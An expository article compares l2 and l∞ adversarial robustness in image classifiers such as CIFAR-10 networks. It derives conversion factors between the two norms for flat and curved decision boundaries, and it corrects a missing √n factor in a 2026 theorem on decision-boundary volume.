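# Comparing l2 and l-infinity robustness, and whether adversarial examples under the two norms share a common geometry

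## Adversarial perturbations, norms and the claim that one constant links them

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to keep its answer when someone alters its input slightly. Researchers have studied it mostly on images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. How robust a classifier appears depends on how one measures the change. The two standard measures are the change's total Euclidean length, called its l2 norm, and the largest change to any single pixel value, called its l∞ norm. Whether a single constant converts robustness under one norm into robustness under the other depends on the shape of the surface where the classifier's answer changes.

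### Classifiers and their decision boundaries

An image classifier takes a list of n numbers, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, n is 3072, because each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. Researchers usually rescale these values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so a change of 8/255 is eight steps on the original scale.

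Each image is a point in a 3072-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each answer, and the decision boundary is the surface where the regions meet. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that moves an image across that boundary.

A classifier can be perfectly accurate and still have its boundary very close to every image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows this with a toy example. One class of images contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A classifier that adds up the pixel values gets every image right, but shifting all the pixels by a flips its answer, and a can be arbitrarily small.

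### Three norms

If an image has three brightness values and a perturbation changes them by 2, −1 and 2 steps, the perturbation's l1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Its l2 norm is its ordinary length, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Its l∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, 2. Two other perturbations with the same l∞ norm show how much the three norms can differ.

| Change | l1 | l2 | l∞ | l2 divided by l∞ |
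|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 2) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 3.46 | 2 | 1.73 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The value in the last column is smallest when only one number changes and largest, at √3, when all three change by the same amount. Changes with l2 norm up to some limit fill a ball around the image, and those with l∞ norm up to the same limit fill a cube.

### Radius and robust accuracy

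The robustness radius of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. Each input has an l2 radius, r_2, and an l-infinity radius, r_∞, and the ratio r_2 / r_∞ is the conversion factor at that input.

Published results report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may use any perturbation up to a fixed budget ε. Robust accuracy is much coarser than the radii themselves, which are rarely reported. Suppose one network has l2 radii of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on four images, and another has 3, 3, 3 and 0.4. At a budget of 0.5, both have 75% robust accuracy, although the second network's radii are four or five times as large.

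*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool the model at every perturbation budget, rather than reporting it at only one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy at a range of l2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed.

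The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted the defended networks on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, and found 98 at the l∞ budget, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.4%, and 20 at the l2 budget, with a mean of 76.4%. This gap does not show that networks resist l2 attacks better, because the two lists contain different networks and Bunzel describes the l2 budget as the weaker threat. The l2 budget is about 16 times the l∞ budget, but nothing in the definition of robust accuracy makes 16 the right conversion factor between the norms.

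### Attacks, and why they only bound the radius

To find a perturbation, an attacker usually follows the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving each pixel value up or down by ε according to the sign of the gradient there. The resulting perturbation has l∞ norm ε and, if no gradient entry is zero, l2 norm √n · ε, the largest possible for that l∞ norm. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted ball or cube, moves back to the nearest permitted point.

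Both methods keep the perturbation within a fixed budget. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, so they return a distance for each image. Some versions shrink the perturbation after each success and enlarge it after each failure.

Adversarial training defends a network by replacing each training image with a perturbed version chosen to raise the loss, then adjusting the network to classify that version correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem in which the attacker maximises the loss within the budget and the developer minimises that maximum loss. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest l∞ attack. The most robust network in Bunzel's l∞ list reaches 75.28%.

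A successful attack proves that the radius is no larger than the perturbation it found. It doesn't give a lower bound, because the search may have missed a smaller perturbation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore distinguishes attacks from certificates, which prove that no perturbation within some distance changes the answer.

This is a particular problem for conversion factors, because dividing one upper bound by another gives a number that may be too high or too low. The errors don't reliably cancel. Scionis and colleagues compared their minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind RobustBench's rankings, on 13 networks that they had not used to design their method. In l2, their attacks lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, while in l∞ AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more. A researcher who relied on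 AutoAttack alone would have overestimated l2 robustness more than l∞ robustness on those networks, and so would have overestimated the conversion factor too.

### What holds for every classifier

One relation between the two radii needs no measurement at all:

r_∞ ≤ r_2 ≤ √n · r_∞

The bounds r_∞ ≤ r_2 ≤ √n · r_∞ follow from the pattern in the table above and hold whatever the shape of the boundary. Any perturbation's l2 norm is at least its l∞ norm and at most √n times its l∞ norm. The smallest l2 perturbation that crosses the boundary therefore has an l∞ norm of at most r_2, so r_∞ cannot exceed r_2. Likewise, the smallest l∞ perturbation that crosses has an l2 norm of at most √n · r_∞, so r_2 cannot exceed √n · r_∞.

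For CIFAR-10, √n is 55.4. An image with an l∞ radius of 8/255 may therefore have an l2 radius anywhere from 0.031 to 1.74. An l2 radius of 0.5 allows an l∞ radius anywhere from 2.3/255, which is nearly invisible, to 127.5/255, half the full brightness range.

No sharper inequality holds for all classifiers, because very simple classifiers attain both of the existing bounds. The pixel-summing classifier from the toy example has a factor of exactly √n, since the smallest perturbation that fools it, in either norm, shifts every pixel by a. A classifier that compares one pixel value with a threshold has a factor of 1, since only that pixel matters and a change to a single pixel has the same size in both norms. Any tighter conversion requires knowledge of the particular boundary.

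Another common way to make l2 and l∞ budgets comparable is to choose the l2 ball with the same volume as the l∞ cube. Fawzi and colleagues calculate that the ball's radius is then about 0.48√n times the l∞ budget when the input dimension n is large, or 27 times for CIFAR-10. They were responding to an earlier comparison on handwritten digits, which set an l2 budget of 3.96 against an l∞ budget of 3.96/√n and favoured l∞ because the l2 ball contained images of a different digit. But that cube lies inside the ball, and its share of the ball's volume approaches zero as n grows, so the comparison was bound to make l2 look worse.

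*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) used a simpler formula, √(n/π), to pair an l∞ budget of 2/255 on CIFAR with an l2 budget of 36/255. The l2 figure matches n = 1024, the number of pixels; with all 3072 colour values, the formula gives about 63/255. Whichever n is used, the factor comes only from matching the volumes of a ball and a cube. It makes the two tests comparable in that one sense, but doesn't show how far any network's decision boundary lies from an image in either norm.

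### The claim from 2026

*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, March 2026) makes a claim about the boundary itself. Burfitt and colleagues wanted to know whether networks that generalise well, meaning they classify unseen images correctly, have simpler decision boundaries. They measured simplicity by the boundary's total surface volume and were not studying robustness.

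Burfitt and colleagues could not measure the decision boundary directly in 3072 dimensions, so they estimated the volume of a thin layer around it. Hermann Weyl published a formula in 1939 showing that the volume of all points within a small distance ε of a smooth surface is approximately 2ε times the surface's own volume. The researchers drew 100,000 random points from a chosen region, such as the surroundings of the training images, attacked each point with FGSM, and measured the share whose label flipped within ε. They used values of ε between 0.0003 and 0.003, less than one brightness step.

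Weyl's formula requires l2 distances, whereas FGSM works in l∞. An l2 attack would have removed the mismatch, but they preferred FGSM because it takes little compute to run on so many points. To justify the substitution, they offered a theorem that for randomly oriented flat boundaries, the ratio of the two distances concentrates around one value as n grows. (The published value, about 0.80, breaks the inequality above because it is below 1. It is missing a factor of √n, which would bring it to about 44 for CIFAR-10.) They also cited an earlier measurement in which real boundaries near images were flat in almost all directions. From this they concluded that the best l2 and l∞ adversarial examples "should in general lie within the same high dimensional low curvature submanifold", and that the two distances therefore differ by roughly a constant factor.

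If the factor linking the two norms is the same everywhere, the l∞ layer is an l2 layer of a different thickness, and every volume in the study changes by the same proportion. If the factor varies along one network's boundary, the count gives extra weight to the stretches where it is high. If it varies between networks, one network can appear to have more boundary than another merely because its factor is larger. Burfitt and colleagues compared networks trained with different rates of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so they need the factor to be stable both within each network and from one network to another.

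### Three claims in one

The argument thus bundles together three statements that can be true or false separately.

The shared-piece claim is that, for a given image, the smallest l2 and l∞ perturbations reach the same nearly flat piece of the boundary, though not necessarily at the same point. A growing l2 ball touches a flat surface where the line from its centre meets the surface at a right angle, whereas a growing l∞ ball is a cube and usually touches the surface with a corner. The claim fails if the boundary bends between these two points. It also fails if the perturbations lead to different classes, for example if a cat image becomes a dog under one norm and a frog under the other.

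The one-network claim is that a single factor relates l2 and l∞ distances to the decision boundary for all inputs of a given network. If so, the network's l2 robustness curve is its l∞ curve with the horizontal axis stretched, and measuring one curve gives the other. But the factor depends on the boundary's orientation, so it can vary between images even if the boundary is flat near each one. Göpfert and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the boundary is a parabola and every input is at l2 distance 1 from it. The l2 curve therefore jumps from zero to one at a single budget, while the l∞ distances vary and the l∞ curve rises in steps. At some inputs the ratio of l2 to l∞ distance reaches √2, the maximum possible in two dimensions.

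The all-networks claim, that the same factor holds for every network, is the strongest. If it were true, a reader could convert published figures from one norm to the other without access to the network behind them. With a factor of 44, robust accuracy at 8/255 in l∞ would equal robust accuracy at 1.39 in l2, and the usual l2 budget of 0.5 would correspond to only 2.9/255 in l∞. The all-networks claim does not follow from the one-network claim, because the two simple classifiers described earlier each have an exactly constant factor, but it is 55.4 for one and 1 for the other.

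Trained networks might resemble one another far more than those two do. But if they shared a common factor, any set of them would rank in the same order under both norms, provided the ranking uses the whole robustness curve. Scionis and colleagues ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 networks this way, and a network trained against l∞ attacks came first in l∞ but sixteenth in l2.

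## Exact results for flat boundaries

If a classifier's decision boundary is a plane, its l2 radius is the same constant multiple of its l∞ radius at every input, so the one-network claim holds exactly. The constant depends on how the plane is tilted relative to the pixel axes. For CIFAR-10 it can range from 1 to 55.4, but it is almost always close to 44 for a randomly tilted plane.

### The distance from an input to a plane

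A two-class linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the products and adds an offset b. The resulting score is w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values and w is the list of weights. The classifier outputs one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is zero. In n dimensions, the boundary is a plane of n − 1 dimensions, and w is its normal vector, which is perpendicular to it.

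A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To reach the plane, an attacker needs a δ for which w·δ cancels the score.

Suppose first that the attacker may move each pixel value by up to r. The attacker does best by moving every value by the full r, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Pixel value i then changes the score by r·|w_i|, and all of them together change it by r·‖w‖_1, where ‖w‖_1 is the l1 norm of the weights. The attacker reaches the plane when this total equals the absolute value of the score.

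If the limit applies to the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the most efficient direction is along w itself, and a step of length r in that direction changes the score by r·‖w‖_2. The two radii are therefore

r_2 = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_2

r_∞ = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_1

Suppose a classifier of three-pixel images has weights 2, −1 and 2, and an image has a score of 15. The weights have an l1 norm of 5 and an l2 norm of 3, so the l2 radius is 15/3 = 5 and the l∞ radius is 15/5 = 3. The smallest l2 perturbation that lowers the score to 0 is (−3.33, 1.67, −3.33), and the smallest l∞ perturbation that does so is (−3, 3, −3).

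Dividing one formula by the other gives the conversion factor:

r_2 / r_∞ = ‖w‖_1 / ‖w‖_2

The score cancels, and nothing else in the formula depends on the image, so in the example the factor is 5/3 for every image, regardless of its distance from the boundary.

Dividing the conversion factor by √n, its largest possible value, gives the density of the normal vector, ‖w‖_1 / (√n · ‖w‖_2). The density is 1 if all the weights have the same size and 1/√n if only one is non-zero.

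### Stretched curves, and why rankings can still change

Göpfert and colleagues stated this result in terms of robustness curves. By their Theorem 1, any linear classifier's curves in any two of the l1, l2 and l∞ norms differ only by a constant scaling of the horizontal axis. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, extended the theorem to all lp norms and gave the constant, which for l2 and l∞ is ‖w‖_1 / ‖w‖_2, as above.

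However, each classifier has its own constant. Risse and colleagues warned that the robustness curves of two linear classifiers may therefore cross in one norm and not in the other. For example, there could be two inputs, (2, 0) and (6, 4), and two classifiers. Classifier A has its boundary where the first number is zero, and classifier B has its boundary where the two numbers sum to zero.

| Classifier | Conversion factor | l∞ radii of the two inputs | l2 radii of the two inputs |
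|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| B | 1.41 | 1 and 5 | 1.41 and 7.07 |

In l∞, A is at least as robust as B at every budget. In l2, which one is more robust depends on the budget. With a budget of 1.7, an attacker can fool B on one of the two inputs and A on neither. With a budget of 6.5, the attacker can fool A on both inputs and B on only one.

The reversal can be much larger in high dimensions. Göpfert and colleagues examined an example from earlier research on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and d weak features, each mostly noise but shifted slightly towards the label by η. One linear classifier uses only the strong feature, so its boundary lies at distance 1 from every input in both norms. Another averages the weak features, and its conversion factor is √d.

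With 3071 weak features and η = 0.054, the averaging classifier is right 99.9% of the time. Its typical l∞ radius is 0.054, compared with 1 for the strong-feature classifier, so it is much less robust in l∞. But its typical l2 radius is 3, and it has the larger l2 radius on about 98% of inputs. Göpfert and colleagues concluded that linear classifiers are too simple to show every effect of the choice of norm, because changing the norm only rescales their curves. That is true of each classifier separately, but the norm can still determine which of two classifiers is more robust, even when both have flat boundaries.

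With more than two classes, the conversion factor can vary between images even if the classifier is linear. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has ten scores, and nine planes separate an image's class from the others. Each plane has its own normal vector and so its own factor. Suppose the plane towards "dog" has a factor of 40 and lies at l2 distance 1.0 from a cat image, while the plane towards "frog" has a factor of 48 and lies at l2 distance 1.1. The l∞ distances are 1.0/40 = 0.0250 and 1.1/48 = 0.0229, so the smallest l2 perturbation changes the prediction to "dog" and the smallest l∞ perturbation changes it to "frog". The conversion factor at this image is 1.0/0.0229 = 43.6, between the factors of the two planes. A linear classifier with many classes therefore satisfies the one-network claim only approximately if its planes differ in density.

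### A plane with a random tilt

The range from 1 to 55.4 is too wide to be of much use, so we need the factor for a typical plane. The simplest model of a typical plane is one whose normal vector is equally likely to point in any direction. We can generate such a vector by drawing each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The average size of a weight is then √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average square is 1. With thousands of weights, the l1 norm is therefore close to 0.80n and the l2 norm close to √n. Their ratio is close to 0.80√n, or more precisely √(2n/π). The exact average, for any n, is

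n · Γ(n/2) / (√π · Γ((n+1)/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For n = 3072 both formulas give 44.2.

The factor also hardly varies from one random plane to another. The average of its square is exactly 1 + 2(n−1)/π, and the square of its average is about 2n/π + 1/π. The variance is the difference between these, which tends to 1 − 3/π, or about 0.045, as n grows, so the standard deviation is about 0.21 whatever the image size. For CIFAR-10, about 95% of random planes have a factor between 43.8 and 44.6.

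The average, by contrast, grows with the square root of n, so a constant for one image size can't be used for another. The average is 22.3 for the 28 × 28 grey images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and about 310 for 224 × 224 colour photographs.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi had already proved this limit for all lp norms in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), where Proposition 1 gives √(2n/π) in the l∞ case. They studied how much random noise a classifier tolerates compared with an adversarial perturbation. They found that if noise shifts each pixel value independently by a random amount up to some maximum, the tolerable maximum is r_∞ times ‖w‖_1 / ‖w‖_2, up to a constant that depends on how often the noise may change the answer. An l∞ attack pushes every pixel value in the harmful direction, whereas random pushes mostly cancel, so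 the conversion factor also measures roughly how much an attacker gains from knowing which way to push each one.

A random tilt may not be a good model of a trained classifier. Rotating the input space preserves l2 distances but changes l∞ distances, which measure the largest change to any single pixel, so the model has to assume that training does not systematically favor particular pixels. Franceschi and colleagues saw a sign that this assumption fails in VGG-19, a 19-layer image network. They added noise only to the bright pixels of 30,000 photographs and compared the amount the network tolerated with the l2 radius. The ratio mostly stayed within the range they had predicted for random normal vectors, but exceeded it for images with a lot of white. They suggested that white pixels often belong to the background, so the network's normal vectors are not random with respect to them.

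### The missing √n in Theorem 5.1

For the same random plane, Theorem 5.1 of Burfitt and colleagues gives the average of r_2 / r_∞ as √n · Γ(n/2) / (√π · Γ((n+1)/2)), which is the exact average above divided by √n. As n grows, this approaches √(2/π), the impossible value of 0.80 mentioned earlier.

The error comes from where the proof places the input. To simplify the calculation, Burfitt and colleagues assume that the input lies at l∞ distance 1 from the plane. They then shift the plane so that it passes through the origin, flip the axes so that no weight is negative, and place the input at (1, …, 1)/√n. The l2 distance from this point to the plane is ‖w‖_1 / (√n · ‖w‖_2), and they compute its average correctly. But while the point has an l2 norm of 1, its l∞ norm and its l∞ distance to the plane are both 1/√n, rather than the assumed 1. Dividing the average by 1/√n restores the missing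 factor of √n.

They therefore calculated the density of the normal vector, and the theorem is correct if read as a statement about density. Its variance bound also contains a slip, because the last line of the proof drops a π. The printed bound, (π − 2)/n, is still true, but it is about 25 times the actual variance of the density when n is large. This explains a gap that Burfitt and colleagues noticed. For n = 3000, their bound allows up to a 15% chance that the ratio differs from its average by 0.05 or more. That difference is about 13 times the actual standard deviation, and in a simulation with 10,000 samples they found the chance to be effectively zero.

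The correction doesn't affect the main use of the theorem, because Burfitt and colleagues needed only proportionality between the two distances. For networks with the same input size, a constant of 44 works as well as 0.80. But the correction changes the thickness of the layer they measured. For a randomly tilted plane, the points within l∞ distance 0.003 are the points within l2 distance 0.13, whereas the printed constant would give 0.0024. The true layer is therefore 55 times as thick as the printed constant implies, and at its thickest it reaches about a quarter of the usual l2 attack budget. This matters because Weyl's formula requires a layer that is thin compared with the scale on which the boundary bends.

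The proportionality also assumes that the boundary is tilted at random. The theorem would apply to trained networks only if the normal vectors along their boundaries had nearly the same density everywhere, and a calculation about random planes cannot establish that.

### Two directions to the same plane

The smallest l2 perturbation points straight at the plane, along w or directly opposite to it. The smallest l∞ perturbation follows the signs of the weights, because it moves every pixel value by the same amount. If no weight is zero, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

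‖w‖_1 / (√n · ‖w‖_2)

which is the density again. For a random plane the density is 0.80 and the angle is 37°.

The two perturbations and the line between their end points form a right-angled triangle, because the l2 perturbation meets the plane at a right angle and both end points lie in the plane. For a CIFAR-10 image with an l∞ radius of 8/255 and a randomly tilted boundary, the l2 perturbation has length 1.39, and the l∞ perturbation has length 1.74 because it changes all 3072 values by 8/255. The end points are therefore 1.05 apart, or 0.76 times the l2 radius.

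The shared-piece claim is trivially true for a single plane. For any real network, the distance between the end points matters, because the plane formulas can apply to a curved boundary only if it stays nearly flat over a region that includes both points. In this example, the distance between the points is three quarters of the distance from the image to the boundary.

Neither perturbation is a good substitute for the other. The l∞ perturbation is 25% larger than necessary in l2, while the l2 perturbation is about three times as large as necessary in l∞. This is because the l2 perturbation changes pixel values in proportion to their weights, and the largest of 3072 normally distributed weights is usually between three and four times the standard deviation.

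The angle can also exaggerate the difference between the two attacks. Suppose that one weight is 1 and each of the other 3071 is one millionth. The smallest l2 perturbation changes essentially one pixel value. The smallest l∞ perturbation moves all 3072 by the same amount, because even a tiny weight contributes a little, and the angle between the two perturbations is 89°. Yet an l∞ attacker who moved only the important value would have to move it just 0.3% further. A wide angle between two attacks' perturbations therefore doesn't prove that the attacks exploit different features of the classifier.

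### Dense and sparse normal vectors

The random-plane constant comes from assuming that the weights are normally distributed. By the same reasoning, for other distributions the density is close to the weights' mean absolute value divided by their root mean square when n is large. The density is lower when the weights differ more in size.

| Weights | Density | Conversion factor for n = 3072 | l2 radius if r_∞ = 8/255 |
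|---|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 1 | 55.4 | 1.74 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.87 | 48.0 | 1.51 |
| Normal distribution (random plane) | 0.80 | 44.2 | 1.39 |
| Laplace distribution | 0.71 | 39.2 | 1.23 |
| Normal distribution for 10% of weights, the rest zero | 0.25 | 14.0 | 0.44 |
| One non-zero weight | 0.018 | 1 | 0.031 |

Replacing the normal distribution with the Laplace distribution, which has more very small and very large values, lowers the factor by only 11%, so moderately heavy tails have little effect on the constant. Setting most of the weights to zero lowers the factor far more. If only k weights are non-zero, the factor cannot exceed √k, whatever their sizes. A classifier that relies on only 100 of the 3072 pixel values has a factor of at most 10.

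The same rule applies to the customary CIFAR-10 budgets, which are 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞. Their ratio, 15.9, is the conversion factor of any plane with a density of 0.29, such as one with 254 weights of equal magnitude and zeros everywhere else. For a random plane at these budgets, an l∞ attack reaches inputs nearly three times as far from the boundary as an l2 attack does.

Density depends only on the sizes of the weights, not their positions in the image, but it is harder to predict when neighbouring weights are similar. Neighbouring pixels in images tend to be alike, and a classifier may give them similar weights. If so, 3072 weights contain much less independent information than 3072 separate draws, and the factor would vary more from plane to plane than the standard deviation of 0.21 suggests. Finding where in this range the boundaries of trained networks lie requires measuring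 them.

### Three rival constants for one budget

There are at least three defensible ways to match an l2 budget to an l∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and none gives the usual 0.5.

| Rule | l2 budget divided by l∞ budget | l2 match for 8/255 | l∞ match for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, √n | 55.4 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| Random plane, √(2n/π) | 44.2 | 1.39 | 2.9/255 |
| Equal volume, √(2n/(πe)) | 26.8 | 0.84 | 4.8/255 |
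| Customary budgets | 15.9 | 0.50 | 8/255 |

The worst-case rule uses the smallest ball that contains the cube of permitted l∞ perturbations. It gives a guarantee for every boundary shape, but most of the ball lies outside the cube, so the rule also requires robustness to many perturbations that are not permitted.

The random-plane rule estimates where a flat boundary lies, and it also has a geometric meaning. The distance from a cube's centre to a plane that just touches the cube depends on the plane's tilt. Averaged over all tilts, this distance is half the cube's average width. An l2 ball with the same average width has a radius 44.2 times the l∞ budget.

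The equal-volume rule of Fawzi and colleagues compares a cube and a ball of the same volume. A cube that allows changes of up to ε in each coordinate has volume (2ε)^n, and a ball of radius R has volume π^(n/2) · R^n / Γ(n/2 + 1). Setting the two equal and approximating the gamma function for large n gives R = √(2n/(πe)) · ε. This is smaller than the random-plane constant by a factor of √e, or about 1.65, because a cube is wider on average than a ball of the same volume. A random plane that just touches the cube therefore usually lies well outside the ball.

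Fawzi and colleagues wanted a fair way to decide which norm better separates harmless changes from changes that turn an image into a different object, not a way to convert radii. In the comparison on handwritten digits, their rule would raise the l∞ budget from 0.14 to about 0.3. They still thought l∞ was probably the better norm for digits, since almost every pixel is black or white. But they constructed pictures of a basketball and a football that differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel. An l∞ budget of 0.11 is therefore enough to turn one picture into the other, while an l2 budget of equal volume isn't. They concluded that neither norm is better in general.

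For a known linear classifier, none of these rules is needed, because the l2 radius is exactly ‖w‖_1 / ‖w‖_2 times the l∞ radius. If the weights are unknown, only the random-plane rule estimates a radius, and its accuracy depends on the assumption about density. Changing the l∞ budget can matter as much as changing the rule. Risse and colleagues list 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as usual budgets for CIFAR-10. Under the random-plane rule, the two smaller budgets correspond to l2 budgets of 0.35 and 0.69, and the customary 0.5 falls between them.

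### Attacks on trained linear classifiers

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, studied a linear classifier that learns its weights from examples, rather than a random plane. In their basic model, each input coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution, a true linear rule determines the label, and the number of training examples grows in proportion to n. They derived exact formulas for the error under attack in the limit of large n and checked them in simulations with n = 500.

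Vilucchio and colleagues compared the norms at equal strength, where a strength of c means an l2 budget of c/√n or an l∞ budget of c/n. They found that l2 attacks caused more errors and took this as evidence that the geometry of an attack matters beyond the difference in budgets. However, their scaling follows the worst-case rule, with an l2 budget exactly √n times the l∞ budget. Every permitted l∞ perturbation is therefore also a permitted l2 perturbation, so l∞ attacks could not have caused more errors.

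In Vilucchio and colleagues' formulas, the l∞ attack shifts the classifier's score by √(2/π), or about 0.80, times as much as the l2 attack when the budgets are paired by √n. This ratio is the density of a normal vector whose weights are normally distributed. So in this model the trained classifier has the same conversion factor as a random plane, √(2n/π), or 17.8 for n = 500. The two attacks would have produced the same error if they had paired the budgets by that factor instead. This is good evidence that learning by itself doesn't change the random-plane constant. But their data have no preferred axes, and photographs lack that symmetry because they have backgrounds and correlated pixels.

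They mainly studied a restricted kind of attack, which they call consistent. A consistent perturbation must fool the classifier while leaving the true rule's score unchanged, so the input's true class stays the same. For two linear classes, the conversion factor is still the same at every input, but it now depends on the part of the classifier's weights that is wrong, because an attacker can no longer exploit what the classifier has in common with the true rule.

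This can change the factor greatly. Suppose the true rule gives all 3072 pixel values a weight of 1, and a classifier has learned the same weights except for one value, which it weights 11. The classifier's ordinary conversion factor is 54.5, close to the maximum. A consistent attacker has to keep the sum of all the pixel values fixed, so it can gain only from the one excess weight. The attack therefore changes mainly that one pixel value, with tiny changes to the others to balance the sum, and the conversion factor is nearly 1.

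## Theory for curved boundaries

If a decision boundary is a plane with normal vector w, the conversion factor is ‖w‖_1 / ‖w‖_2 at every input. This formula is still a good estimate for a curved boundary that stays nearly flat between the points where the smallest l2 and l∞ perturbations meet it. If the normal vector is dense, the boundary may bend quite sharply before the estimate is wrong by 10%, but if only a few entries are non-zero, a very slight bend is enough to cause that error.

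Below, g is the normal vector to the boundary at the point nearest to the input, and c = ‖g‖_1 / ‖g‖_2 is the conversion factor of the tangent plane at that point.

### Boundaries between two parallel planes

Franceschi and colleagues extended their results on random noise from planes to curved boundaries by modelling the boundary as "locally approximately flat". For an input x whose nearest boundary point in some lp norm is x*, the definition uses two planes parallel to the boundary's tangent plane at x*. One is shifted from the tangent plane towards x by a fraction γ of the distance from x to x*, and the other is shifted away from x by the same amount. The classifier is locally approximately flat at x if, within the lp ball of radius η around x, every point on x's side of the nearer plane has the same label as x and every point beyond the farther plane has a different label. Between the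 two planes, the boundary may have any shape.

Franceschi and colleagues used the model to predict how much noise a classifier tolerates and did not compare r_2 with r_∞, but a comparison follows in a few lines. Suppose the model holds in the l2 norm. The two copies then lie at l2 distances (1 − γ)·r_2 and (1 + γ)·r_2 from the input. Dividing by c gives their l∞ distances. A perturbation too small to reach the nearer copy can't change the label, and one that just passes the farther copy must change it, so

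c / (1 + γ) ≤ r_2 / r_∞ ≤ c / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.1 and the random-plane value of c for CIFAR-10, 44.2, the factor lies between 40.2 and 49.1.

This argument works only if the ball contains all the perturbations it uses. An l∞ perturbation just large enough to reach the farther copy can have an l2 norm of up to (1 + γ)·r_2 divided by the density of g, so η must be at least that large. Ignoring the factor of 1 + γ, the ball has to extend about 1.25 times as far as the boundary for a random normal vector, whose density is 0.80, and 55 times as far for a normal vector with a single non-zero entry.

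Franceschi and colleagues note that the model depends on the choice of norm, and this choice makes a large difference for conversion factors. If the model holds in l∞ instead of l2, the ball is a cube, and the same argument requires the cube to contain every l2 perturbation that might reach the boundary. Such a perturbation may change only one pixel value, so the cube must extend by about c·r_∞ in every coordinate. For an l∞ radius of 8/255 and a random normal vector, that is 1.39, more than the full brightness range, and the corners of the cube are at an l2 distance of 77 from the input. In the l2 version, the boundary only needs to be flat out to a distance of about 1.74. Calling a boundary locally flat is therefore informative only if the norm and the size of the ball are given.

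A second difference is that the noise results still hold if the flatness conditions are met only with high probability, as Franceschi and colleagues point out. The comparison of r_2 with r_∞ is not guaranteed to hold in that case, because an attacker needs only one exceptional point. If a narrow bulge in the boundary reaches towards the input in a direction that random noise almost never takes, the tolerance to noise hardly changes, but r_∞ may fall a great deal.

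### The curvature that matters

A second-order approximation shows which bends in the boundary affect the conversion factor. Suppose an attacker moves every pixel value by t, following the signs of g. This brings the input closer to the touching plane by c·t and also carries it sideways, parallel to the plane, by t·√(n − c²). Let k be the boundary's curvature in that sideways direction, counted as positive if the boundary bends towards the input. At that sideways distance, the boundary has come forward from the plane by about ½·k·(n − c²)·t². The attacker therefore crosses it when

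c·t + ½·k·(n − c²)·t² = r_2

The solution t approximates r_∞. More precisely, it approximates an upper bound, since another corner of the cube may reach the boundary sooner. If the bend is gentle, the conversion factor is

r_2 / r_∞ ≈ c · (1 + ½·k·r_2·(1/density² − 1))

This formula includes only the boundary's curvature along the line between the two boundary points. For a CIFAR-10 image, the boundary extends in 3071 independent directions, and the formula omits its curvature at right angles to that line.

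The term 1/density² − 1 is the squared tangent of the angle between the smallest l2 and l∞ perturbations that reach the touching plane. It ranges from 0, if all entries of g have the same size, to 3071, if only one is non-zero. The table gives the smallest radius of curvature, 1/k, at which a boundary bending towards the input changes the factor by no more than 10%.

| Entries of the normal vector | Density | 1/density² − 1 | Smallest radius of curvature |
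|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.80 | 0.57 | 2.6 × r_2 |
| Laplace distribution | 0.71 | 1 | 4.5 × r_2 |
| Normal distribution for 10%, the rest zero | 0.25 | 14.7 | 67 × r_2 |
| One non-zero entry | 0.018 | 3071 | 14,000 × r_2 |

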